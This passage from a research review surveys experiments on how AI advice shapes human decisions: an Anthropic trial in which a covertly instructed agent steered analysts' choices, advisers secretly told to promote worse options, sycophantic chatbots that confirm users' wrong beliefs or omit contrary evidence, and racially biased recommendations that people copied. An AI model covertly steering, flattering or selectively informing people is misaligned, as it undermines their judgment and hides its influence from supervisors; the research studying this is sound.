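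The annotation experiment by Beck and colleagues measured both undercorrection, in which a participant leaves a wrong figure unchanged, and overcorrection, in which a participant changes a correct one. The researchers chose the suggestions themselves and presented them as the work of an AI. They randomly assigned the 2,784 participants to eight versions of the task, half of which began with three correct suggestions and half with three wrong ones. Because they also chose at random who had to supply corrections, it is reasonable to conclude that this requirement caused people to accept more wrong figures. Each participant saw only ten figures, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens after months of the same work.

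### Analysts with an agent that took sides

All these experiments depend on the task having a right answer. Much professional work also involves choosing between several reasonable options, and Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) notes that people usually assume the expert still makes these choices when an AI agent does the work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested this assumption in a randomised trial that it published in October 2026. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, describes the trial.

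Fifty professionals with experience in causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, analysed data about a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its farms. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and then recommend extending it to all farms or ending it. They worked on the task for about an hour with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs, using Claude Opus 4.8 as its model.

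The task required five decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists with their options:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare their changes over time |
| Which farms to assess | All members of the cooperative | Only farms enrolled in the service |
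| How to weight the farms | By production | Each farm equally |
| What to recommend | Extend the service | End it |

A separate coin flip for each analyst and decision determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, never falsify data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the analysts suspected that the agent's preferences came from instructions, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial.

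In the first four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. A coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, so the figure would have been close to 50% if the agent had no influence. The analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative.

KIberblick reports that in 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and many analysts probably had no opinion at that point. In 39% of decisions, analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. This looks like anchoring, except that the agent supplied arguments as well as a starting point. Even among analysts who had already chosen a side, 60% switched when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed.

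#### The final recommendation

The agent had less direct influence on the recommendation to extend or end the service. A recommendation was 17 percentage points more likely when the agent preferred it. If the agent's preference had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time, so the result misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. With only 50 analysts, the trial could easily have missed a real effect of moderate size.

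The agent may have influenced the recommendation mainly through the earlier choices. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), the cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4% before it would extend the service. What the analyst measures and which farms she includes can affect whether the estimate reaches that level. Herdagdelen and colleagues could correctly predict 82% of the recommendations from the agent's preferences in the analytical decisions alone, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. They did not plan this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the 86% figure. Still, it suggests that a manager who checks only whether the final recommendation follows from the numbers would miss most of the agent's influence.

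#### What the analysts said afterwards

The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

A supervisor who later reads the analyst's explanation would see a plausible reason for measuring yield per hectare, but would not learn that the analyst had heard no case for the alternative. This omission is a problem for any reader, even if the analyst sincerely agrees with the machine's argument and the argument is good. Officials who write honest reasons for their decisions could leave out the same information.

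#### Influence without error

Both options were defensible in every decision, so following the agent was not over-reliance. The trial shows that the agent influenced the analysts, but not that it led them into error. It also didn't include a human colleague with the same random preferences, so it can't show that an AI influences people more than a person would. An analyst with no strong view about how to weight farms might accept almost anyone's suggestion.

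The influence could still have serious consequences if many people use the same model. Without instructions to take a side, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. A hundred analysts working alone would probably make different choices, and their disagreement would show readers that the answer depends on the method. If they all follow the same agent, readers lose most of that evidence.

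The agent also improved the technical quality of the work, according to 凤凰网. Serious errors of method or coding affected 55% of the analyses done without it and 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. An employer would have good reason to provide such an agent even knowing about its influence.

Several features of the trial limit how far the 86% figure applies elsewhere. The agent had instructions to argue for one side, which ordinary agents may do less consistently. The trial used only one task, with artificial data, and the analysts knew the methods but not the subject. Nearly a third had worked as analysts for two years or less. The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

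Experience and self-rated expertise did not reliably protect the analysts, although experience had helped the radiologists and pathologists. This may be because a very experienced radiologist can recognise that a suggestion is wrong, while expertise gives an analyst no decisive reason to reject an option that is as defensible as its rival. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) observed 20 professionals using an agent for a data-science hiring test, where solutions could be invalid, and found some benefit from expertise. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work. People who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Participants chose how much to delegate, so this pattern may have arisen simply because weaker participants delegated more.

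Another 2026 experiment gives more direct evidence that an AI can steer people towards bad choices. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes how Sabour, Liu and colleagues asked 233 people to rate their options in everyday financial or emotional decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Each decision had one option designed to be best and three worse ones. Participants then consulted an AI adviser and rated the options again. Advisers with a hidden instruction to promote a worse option raised the odds that people would prefer it roughly five- to eightfold, compared with a neutral adviser. In the financial decisions, 79% to 87% of participants still called these advisers helpful. User satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of the quality of advice, though deliberately misleading advice may be more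 persuasive than accidentally wrong advice.

### From experiments to decisions about people's rights

These experiments can show that advice changes decisions, because random assignment makes the groups alike apart from the advice. Researchers also plant errors in the advice so that they can count the resulting mistakes. But these controls remove much of what happens when an official decides about someone's liberty or income.

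In experiments, researchers choose how often the advice is wrong. It was wrong in 12 of the 40 later mammograms in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, and in 28 of the 60 in the *Radiology* study. If wrong advice overturns a correct judgment a third of the time, it causes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases when 30% of the advice is wrong, but about seven when 2% is wrong. This calculation assumes that people are equally likely to catch an error however rare errors are, but research on the prevalence effect suggests they are not. Real systems also do not always have lower error rates than experiments. Where fraud is rare, most of the claimants a system flags may be innocent, so caseworkers reviewing these flags could see wrong advice more often than the radiologists did.

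Participants in an experiment also lose little if they make a mistake, and no manager asks them why they disagreed with the software. A judge or caseworker may take more care because the decision affects a real person, or may follow a score to avoid blame. An experiment without either pressure cannot show which is stronger. It also leaves out the person affected, who in a real case may supply a missing document, ask for a hearing or appeal. The share of wrong recommendations that participants accept therefore does not measure how many wrongful decisions would stand in practice.

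Another difficulty is that many legal decisions can't be checked against a known correct answer. Further tests can usually establish whether a patient had cancer. But if a judge detains a defendant because of a high risk score, nobody can observe whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released. Whether a claimant's late form amounts to fraud depends on her intentions and on how the law defines fraud. Officials also use discretion, for example when deciding how to average an irregular income or whether an excuse is reasonable.

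Anthropic's coin-flip method suits discretionary decisions better than a wrong-advice test because it doesn't require a right answer. An agency could give its staff invented or closed files, so that nobody's benefit would depend on the outcome. In borderline cases, the system would recommend leniency or severity at random, and the agency would compare the staff's decisions. A large difference between the two groups would show that the recommendation influences the decision, though the agency would still have to judge whether that influence was acceptable.

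Evidence from clinical practice is mixed. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases the mistake led to unnecessary drug treatment. By contrast, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real consultations, found no sign that doctors copied the chatbot's assessments. A computer program could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. This suggests that doctors were not copying wholesale, but the test looked for systematic differences across many notes and would probably miss a few serious errors.

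## Experiments on advice that agrees with what people already believe

Most of the experiments described so far varied whether the advice was right, but others have varied whether it agrees with what the person already believes. These are especially relevant to officials, who often have an opinion about a claimant or suspect before they see a score. Several of the researchers conclude that officials show confirmation bias instead of automation bias. If so, a wrong score is dangerous mainly when it matches an official's own mistaken belief.

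### Dismissing a teacher

In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's three Dutch studies, participants decided which teacher a school should dismiss. They saw scores predicting how well the teachers would perform, along with written evaluations. The evaluations contradicted the scores, so dismissing the lowest-scoring teacher meant following the prediction against other evidence. Some participants believed the scores came from an algorithm, and others believed they came from a human expert. The later studies also varied whether the lowest-scoring teacher had a Moroccan or a Dutch name.

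| Study | Participants | Groups compared | Share who followed the low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 605 citizens | Algorithm or human expert | 11.5% or 11.9% |
| 2 | 904 citizens | Moroccan or Dutch name | 12.3% or 8.6% |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | Moroccan or Dutch name | 5.0% or 8.3% |

In the first study, about one participant in nine followed the algorithm against the written evidence. Participants followed a human expert just as often, so special faith in machines does not explain their choice. Without that comparison, the result might have looked like automation bias. A school board that replaced the algorithm with an expert would probably see the same mistakes.

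The result rules out a large difference between the two advisers, but not a small one. If about half of the participants had each adviser, the true difference could be around five percentage points in either direction. The study also can't show how much either adviser influenced participants, because it had no group who saw only the written evaluations.

*Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) describes experiments on other tasks, in which people relied more on algorithmic than on human advice when estimating something about an image, forecasting the popularity of songs or predicting romantic matches. Researchers who study judgment had expected the opposite in the matchmaking task. Someone forecasting a song's popularity has little evidence to weigh against the advice, whereas the written evaluations gave participants a reason to reject the score. In the series that included the song forecasts,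 national security professionals heavily discounted any advice they received.

#### How much the second study can bear

Participants in the second study followed the low score more often when the teacher had a Moroccan name, as selective adherence predicts. If about 450 people saw each name, the difference of 3.7 percentage points amounts to about 17 decisions.

The p-value is 0.042 on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test, which counts differences in both directions, gives 0.083, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A one-sided test is defensible when researchers have a clear prediction, as these did, but the third study then found a difference in the opposite direction, which such a test ignores. The two-sided p-value implies that the true difference in the second study could be anything from half a point in the opposite direction to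 about eight points in the predicted one.

A firmer result would still leave another explanation open. Prejudiced participants might be more willing to dismiss a teacher with a Moroccan name even without seeing a score. The result would then reflect ordinary discrimination, with no added effect from the score.

The second study also did not support the idea that people feel freer to act on a prejudice when the advice comes from an algorithm rather than a human. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no significant difference in selective adherence between the two advisers. However, this test compares two small differences, so its result is about twice as uncertain as the 3.7 points. If selective adherence were two points with a human adviser and six with an algorithm, a study of this size would usually miss the difference. The second study is a reason to look for selective adherence, but stronger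 evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as Green and Chen's experiments with risk scores for Black and white defendants.

#### Why the civil servants differed

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran the third study shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. They suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more aware of discrimination and of bias in algorithms.

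The results give this explanation some support. Between the second and third studies, the share who followed the low score barely changed for the teacher with a Dutch name, from 8.6% to 8.3%, but fell from 12.3% to 5.0% for the teacher with a Moroccan name. If civil servants were simply more careful readers than other citizens, both shares should have fallen. Chance is also unlikely to explain the whole reversal. If about half of the civil servants saw each name, a gap as large as theirs would arise by chance less than 2% of the time, so the statistical evidence for it is stronger than for the gap in the second study.

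But the participants had also changed. They were now civil servants, who may have been more alert to discrimination all along. They may also have recognised what the scenario was testing and given the answer they thought proper, in which case their answers would be weak evidence of how they treat real files. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc proposed the scandal as an explanation after the result surprised them, so it still has to be tested separately. One test would be to repeat the study with civil servants in a country without such a scandal. If they also followed the score less often for the minority teacher, the scandal could hardly be the reason.

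### Police officers and escape routes

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, studied beliefs that Dutch police officers had formed through training and experience, rather than stereotypes. The 124 officers read scenarios about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and chose one of two places to intercept the suspects. A mock AI system, modelled on one that the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the places.

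The researchers knew from interviews with other officers which place most police would favour. Officers expect people who rob cash machines to escape by motorway in a fast car, for example, so one of the places was near a motorway entrance. The system recommended, at random, either the place that fitted this professional judgment or the one that did not. In some cases it also gave a one-sentence reason.

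The officers completed 294 scenarios and rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7:

| Recommendation | Average trust without explanation | Average trust with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fits professional judgment | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Contradicts professional judgment | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Overall, officers' trust was 0.38 points higher when the recommendation matched what they already believed (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62), or about a third of a standard deviation. The gap was largest between the two groups that received no explanation, but these groups also differed in their general trust in technology (5.60 and 5.03). Selten and colleagues doubt that this difference affected their findings much, and note that the recommendations themselves may have changed how officers felt about technology. Among officers who received explanations, general trust in technology was nearly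 equal, and the gap in trust in the recommendation was about half as large.

Explanations raised trust by an estimated 0.13 points, which was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that explanations don't matter, because the confidence interval (−0.13 to 0.40) includes an effect as large as that of professional judgment. The explanations were very short. In the robbery scenario, the explanation for choosing the place near the motorway was that suspects often flee that way, which the officers already knew. The explanation for the other place was that it would stop the suspects from fleeing into the neighbouring town.

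In the study by Selten and colleagues, even the recommendations that contradicted officers' professional judgment scored well above 4, the middle of the scale. This result is milder than their claim that officers trust only the recommendations that confirm what they already thought.

The article does not report how often the officers followed each type of recommendation, which matters more than their ratings. Its regression results imply that they followed the AI in about 58% of scenarios, or 170 of 294. Only 132 recommendations fitted professional judgment, so even if the officers followed all of those, they also followed at least 38 of the 162 that contradicted it, or 23%. Some officers would have chosen those places anyway. The researchers could have estimated how many from a group that received no recommendations, but they left that group out of the analysis because it did not test their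 hypotheses.

### Psychologists and triage

The police study inferred what each officer believed from what other officers had said. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) instead asked mental health professionals and psychology students with a strong understanding of assessment for their own judgement. Participants read about a patient and made a diagnosis before a mock AI system gave its assessment and a triage recommendation (advice on how to prioritise the patient's care).

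Participants trusted the recommendation more, and accepted it more often, when it matched their own diagnosis. Those who reported more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that differed from their judgment. Bashkirova and Krpan conclude that practitioners favour AI suggestions that match their existing beliefs, rather than trusting AI unconditionally or following it completely.

However, acceptance is a poor measure of this because a psychologist who has already reached the same diagnosis counts as having accepted the advice even if she ignored it. Trust is more informative because she could agree with the system and still think it unreliable. The greater scepticism of self-described experts could be stubbornness, or it could be justified if they are more accurate. AI may also add little to psychologists' existing habit of seeking information that confirms their diagnoses, which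 Neal, MacLean and colleagues (2024) concluded is robust.

### When it is reasonable to prefer agreement

People with good judgment should trust a system more when it agrees with them. Suppose an officer is 80% sure that the robbers will take the motorway, and her belief is well founded. She thinks a new system is equally likely to be good (right nine times in ten) or worthless (right half the time). The probability that it is good rises from 50% to about 60% if it recommends the motorway, and falls to 34% if it recommends the back road. Both changes in her trust are correct, yet a researcher who measured them would find the same pattern as in the police study.

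If her belief about motorways is wrong, the same reasoning leads her to treat the system's disagreement as a sign that it is unreliable, when it could have corrected her. To detect confirmation bias, researchers therefore need to know how often people's first judgments are right and how far people should revise those judgments when advice contradicts them. The task in the police study had no correct answer, and neither that study nor the triage study shows that participants discounted contrary advice more than they should have.

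Agreement between a person and a system is also weaker evidence that they are right when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a caseworker is right in 80 files out of 100 and a system is right in 85. If their errors are independent, they agree in 71 files and are both wrong in three of those, about 4%. If the developers trained the system on the decisions of similar caseworkers, the two might both be wrong in ten files. They would then agree in 85 files, and about 12% of those agreements would be wrong.

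*AI and XAI second opinion* describes a debate in medical ethics about using AI for second opinions. Kempt and Nagel would accept an AI's second opinion unless it differs significantly from the first doctor's, while Jongsma and Sand want another human opinion whether or not the AI agrees. Kempt and Nagel's rule means that no other person reviews a false confirmation, which is a wrong judgment that the AI agrees with. Jongsma and Sand's rule requires somebody to re-examine every case, including the large majority in which doctor and AI are both right. As a compromise, an office that uses AI for second opinions could send a random sample of agreements to another reviewer, to at least estimate how many are wrong.

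### Chatbots that agree with their users

A fraud score is usually fixed before the caseworker opens the file, but a chatbot's answer about the same file may depend on what she has told it. Language models tend to agree with their users even at the expense of the truth, which researchers call sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites a test of seven model families in which the models agreed with users' stated wrong beliefs 64% of the time on average.

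They argue that sycophancy can mislead a person who has no confirmation bias. Suppose somebody sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and thinks two rules equally likely, "even numbers going up by two" and "any even numbers". She mentions the first rule to a chatbot, which offers 8, 10, 12 as another example. She assumes the chatbot picked it at random from the sets that fit the true rule. If only one in ten sets of even numbers goes up by two, the example looks ten times as likely under the first rule, so she becomes 91% sure of that rule. Her arithmetic is right, but the chatbot chose the example to fit her guess and would have offered it under either rule, so she should still be at 50%.

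The same argument applies to a population of users. If ten out of 100 people start with the right rule, about ten will hold it after talking to the chatbot, but all 100 will be more confident in the rule they started with.

To test this, Batista and Griffiths adapted Wason's rule-finding task for 557 online participants. The true rule was that all three numbers had to be even. Over three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated how likely it was to be right, and between rounds a chatbot running GPT-5.1 showed them another set of numbers that obeyed the rule. The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions in five groups:

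| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Freely, but with praise for the participant | 11.8% | Not given separately |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm every guess. People given random examples found the rule five times as often as those using the ordinary chatbot. However, the planned comparison between confirming and contradicting examples was not statistically significant (8.4% against 14.1%, p = 0.143). More people also dropped out when the examples were random. About 16% of that group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot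 confirmed. If the most frustrated participants left, those who remained may have been unusually good at the task.

People who saw random examples became less confident in their guesses, with good reason, since 70% of them still failed to find the rule. People who used the ordinary chatbot became more confident even though they were nearly always wrong.

#### Advice on real choices

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether a chatbot that agrees with people pushes them towards more extreme decisions. The study used 1,510 Americans and 30 tasks, which included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and estimating a tax bill. Participants said which way they were leaning on each task. They then either decided alone or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes.

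The chatbot was clearly sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Without the chatbot, the choices of people with opposite leanings were about one standard deviation apart, yet talking to it narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth. The conversations also made people somewhat more accurate in tasks with a right answer. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would drive people further apart.

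A second version of the chatbot had instructions to help users feel confident in their leaning, and 77% of its considerations supported that leaning. This version neither narrowed the gap nor widened it significantly. The added sycophancy therefore removed a benefit that the ordinary chatbot provided.

Conlon and Schwardmann favour the explanation that people expect a chatbot to flatter them and so discount its support, much as an employer discounts praise in a reference letter. People still learn from the facts and objections the chatbot raises. Those who used AI at least weekly moved further from their first leaning than those who used it less, which fits with users learning to discount its support.

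Differences in design may explain why the two experiments seem to conflict. In the rule-finding task, the chatbot supplied all the new evidence, and its examples looked like plain data that users had no clear reason to discount, whereas in the decision tasks more than a third of the considerations went against the user's view. Both experiments also suggest that selective evidence does more damage than flattery. Slightly more users ended up with the right rule when the chatbot praised them than when they used the ordinary one, and in the decision tasks the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did.

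A chatbot's omissions therefore matter to a caseworker. If she writes that she suspects fraud and asks for a summary of the file, the chatbot may list only accurate facts that point towards fraud. If the summary omits a payslip, she will find that harder to correct for than flattery. Neither experiment tested such a case. The participants were not officials, and they made choices for small sums or none at all.

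### Do officials show confirmation bias instead of automation bias?

The evidence does not support replacing one bias with the other as an explanation. The teacher studies found that people don't follow an algorithm more than a human expert, while the police and triage studies found that people prefer advice that matches their own judgment. Neither finding rules out that officials also follow a good deal of wrong advice. The police officers trusted recommendations more when they agreed with them, but still followed at least 23% of those that did not match their own judgment.

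Researchers also use the term confirmation bias for results that could equally be called automation bias. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) had 81 people choose a diagnosis for patients described in short texts and then listen to an AI's recommendation. Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed. The researchers count this as confirmation bias, but people have no reason to change their answer when an adviser agrees with them, and those who give up their own view nearly half the time when contradicted are not holding to it firmly. Since no diagnosis counted as correct, the changes could have been over-reliance or good judgment. Better evidence of confirmation bias was that agreement raised people's confidence while contradiction barely changed it.

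The scenarios also leave out the conditions in which automation bias seems most likely. Participants in the teacher studies had the contrary evidence in front of them, whereas a caseworker with forty files might neglect to look for it. Mistakes had no real consequences, as in the laboratory experiments. Selten and colleagues acknowledge that officers in the field work in teams and under pressure to decide quickly. They add that automation bias occurs mainly where people have long used highly reliable systems, and their officers had never seen the system in the study.

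However, time pressure weakened false confirmation in the tumour-cell study, according to Röthlingshöfer and colleagues. An overworked official might therefore be more likely to skip the evidence but less likely to be falsely reassured by advice that matches their own view. Researchers would have to measure the two effects separately to know which matters more.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a field experiment on real admissions decisions at a selective American college, with 19,545 observations. Admissions officers saw a score beside each application, and the researchers randomly varied which of two similarly accurate models had produced it. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission on average, even when the two models disagreed substantially. This makes it less likely that the teacher studies found low deference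 only because their scenarios were invented. But it does not establish confirmation bias, because officers would have made the same decisions whether they ignored the scores or noticed only the ones they agreed with.

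## Experiments in which the advice itself is discriminatory

A human reviewer may remove a model's bias, as many employers and agencies expect, but may also pass it on or, through selective adherence, increase it. To find out which happens, researchers give people advice with a known bias and compare their decisions with those of people who don't receive the advice.

### Risk scores for Black and white defendants

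In the United States, a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, trained a model on the records of 47,141 released defendants to predict who would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. The model used age, type of offence, and previous arrests, convictions and failures to appear. It did not use race, but among defendants who neither missed a court date nor were arrested again, it still rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones.

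Green and Chen then recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant read profiles of 25 real defendants, including their race, and estimated the chance that each would violate the terms of release. A randomly chosen group also saw the model's score. Everyone could earn a bonus for accuracy. Both groups judged defendants from the same pool of 500, so the researchers could calculate the score's influence on estimates for each defendant:

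influence = (average estimate with score − average estimate without score) ÷ (score − average estimate without score)

This measure of influence resembles the weight of advice, but it compares two groups instead of one person's judgments before and after advice. When the score was lower than the unaided estimate, its influence was about 0.6 for both races. When the score was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. For example, if the average estimate of a defendant's risk is 30% without the score and the score is 40%, the average estimate with the score would be 36.8% for a Black defendant and 35.4% for a white one.

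Participants who saw the score also deviated from it differently depending on the defendant's race. They went above it in 30.0% of predictions about Black defendants and 22.0% of predictions about white defendants, and below it in 29.2% of predictions about Black defendants and 37.2% of those about white defendants. Green and Chen called this pattern "disparate interactions" because people used the same tool in ways that raised risk estimates for one group and lowered them for the other.

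Prejudice may explain only part of this. Race directly affected how much the score influenced participants, but it did not significantly predict departures from the score once the researchers controlled for defendants' records. Participants went above the score for defendants with more arrests and convictions, and Black defendants had more of both on average. The model had already included arrests and convictions in the score, so participants were counting them twice.

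The effect was also small in absolute terms. Green and Chen report that the score's upward influence was 25.9% stronger for Black defendants, but when the score raised estimates, it raised them by an average of 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white ones. This difference of 1.2 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). A second analysis gave p = 0.003, but it treated every prediction as a separate observation. One person's 25 predictions are not independent, so that figure probably overstates the certainty.

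Seeing the score improved participants' accuracy by similar proportions for both races. It cut the share of harmless defendants whom they rated as high-risk from 17.7% to 14.8%. Even with the score, this share was 18.3% for Black defendants and 9.0% for white defendants. The model alone rated 10.1% of all harmless defendants as high-risk, so participants who reviewed its scores added errors on balance.

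Participants' opinions of the model's fairness were not significantly related to the actual difference in its errors between Black and white defendants. But participants had little evidence to judge by. About 30% of the released defendants in the data violated their terms, so a typical set of 25 would include about 18 who did not, and the model would wrongly rate fewer than two of those 18 as high-risk, which is too few errors to compare rates between two races. A caseworker who sees only her own files has the same difficulty, but her agency could combine the files of all its staff to make the comparison.

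#### The missing human adviser

Green and Chen's experiment compared algorithmic advice with no advice at all, so it does not show that algorithms are especially likely to cause disparate interactions. People might have used a probation officer's estimates just as unevenly. The comparison is still the relevant one for a court whose judges now decide without advice.

The participants were also not judges, whose real decisions have been studied separately. Green and Chen note that judges have more expertise but also see defendants' names and faces, which could make race more prominent than reading it in a profile does.

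### A hiring experiment with planted racial bias

Green and Chen tested only one model and did not control its bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues introduced the bias themselves so they could vary its strength and direction. Their analysis covers 528 people in the United States who shortlisted candidates for 16 jobs. Eight were high-status jobs paying about $110,000 to $135,000 a year, such as construction manager, nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst. The other eight were low-status jobs paying about $30,000 to $35,000, such as housekeeper, home health aide and usher.

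Participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The researchers had generated these four work histories with ChatGPT and selected ones that 40 other people had rated as similarly good. They signalled race through men's names, such as Todd or Jamal, and roles in organisations, such as treasurer of an Asian student association. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him. Every remaining shortlist therefore had either two White candidates and one non-White, or the reverse.

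Each participant completed four shortlists, the first without AI recommendations. The other three, in random order, had neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations. The neutral version recommended one candidate of each race, while the severe version recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other. The researchers set the moderate level by having three language models rank résumés and copying how often, on average, the models put White candidates at the top. They also made a reversed version that favoured non-White candidates equally strongly.

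| AI recommendations | High-status jobs: AI favoured White candidates | High-status jobs: participants did | Low-status jobs: AI favoured White candidates | Low-status jobs: participants did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately pro-White | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderately pro-non-White | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severely pro-White | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
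| Severely pro-non-White | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

The figures for participants are estimates from a statistical model. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, people showed no significant racial preference. When the recommendations were moderately biased, people's choices were about as lopsided. When the bias was severe, they resisted in only about 10% to 15% of cases.

#### What the 90% measures

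In the study's headline result, people favoured the AI's preferred group up to 90% of the time. This figure is the share of shortlists with a majority from that group, not the share of places that went to it. If 90% of shortlists have two White candidates and one non-White candidate, and the rest have the reverse, each White candidate has a 95% chance of an interview and each non-White candidate has a 55% chance. Without bias, all four would have a 75% chance. The gap of 40 percentage points is still very large, but the design limits how large it can be, because even a participant who followed every severe recommendation had to give the third place to someone from the other group.

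The evidence is stronger for severe bias than for moderate bias. Participants' choices differed significantly from those made without AI in all the severe conditions. They did not differ significantly when the AI was moderately biased towards non-White candidates for low-status jobs, although the share of White-majority shortlists fell from 41% to 23%. The lack of a significant difference between the AI's rate and the participants' rate does not prove that people copied moderate bias exactly.

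#### Why people passed the bias on

Participants had little reason to reject a recommendation, because the four qualified candidates were about equally good. The choice was like the one in Anthropic's trial about how to weight the farms, where either option was defensible. The experiment therefore does not show that people would pass over a clearly better candidate because the AI recommended someone else. But employers often have more good applicants than places, and a small bias in such choices can keep many people from being interviewed.

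The bias was also hard to recognise because each participant saw only one shortlist with moderate bias and one with severe bias. Two White names at the top of one list could mean that the system favoured White candidates or that it had rated those two best on merit. Participants would have needed to see a pattern across many lists to tell which explanation was right.

Prejudice does not seem to have driven the results. Neither participants' unconscious associations between race and status nor their openly stated beliefs predicted their choices. Some participants said afterwards that the recommendations had not been important to them. Severe bias changed participants' choices by only 4% on average when it matched common stereotypes, but by 49.3% when it went against them. Selective adherence would have produced the opposite pattern. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people notice stereotypical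 discrimination more easily, and so are better at resisting it. The analysis was exploratory, so other experiments need to check this result.

Participants were members of an online research panel. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) point out in *Resume-ing Control* that the study did not include human resources professionals.

#### The implicit association test

Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates, and others took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into pairs of categories. If someone sorts faster when "White" shares a key with "high status" than when "Black" does, they unconsciously associate high status more with White people than with Black people.

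University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias dropped 13% when the test came first, and suggests that companies could use such tests in hiring training. The evidence in the paper itself is weaker. The order of the tasks changed how strongly people favoured White candidates for high-status jobs compared with low-status ones (p = 0.006). For high-status jobs, preference for Black candidates rose by 13.0% and for Hispanic candidates by 12.7%. In the comparison with Asian candidates, the change came from low-status jobs, where preference for Asian candidates fell by 12.6%. None of these individual differences was statistically significant.

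The 13% also measures only whether people matched races to jobs in a stereotypical way, not whether they resisted the AI. The paper reports no significant change in how closely they followed biased recommendations, so an employer who used the test to protect applicants from a biased model would be relying on an effect the experiment did not establish.

### Professionals who knew that the system discriminated

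The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran an experiment with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany, and told them about the bias (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each participant chose between two applicants 12 times, either for a job or for a loan.

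The applicants were 528 real people who had already spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. They had also received a small sum that they could invest and then repay as generously as they liked. The professionals earned more if they hired someone who added well or lent to someone who repaid generously, so they had a reason to take the AI's predictions seriously.

One group of professionals had no AI. A second had a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a smaller extent, Germans. The third had a "fair" AI that left out gender and nationality. It was fair in a limited sense, because it still used income, which can differ between men and women. The researchers told users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and users of the fair AI that relying on it would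 not.

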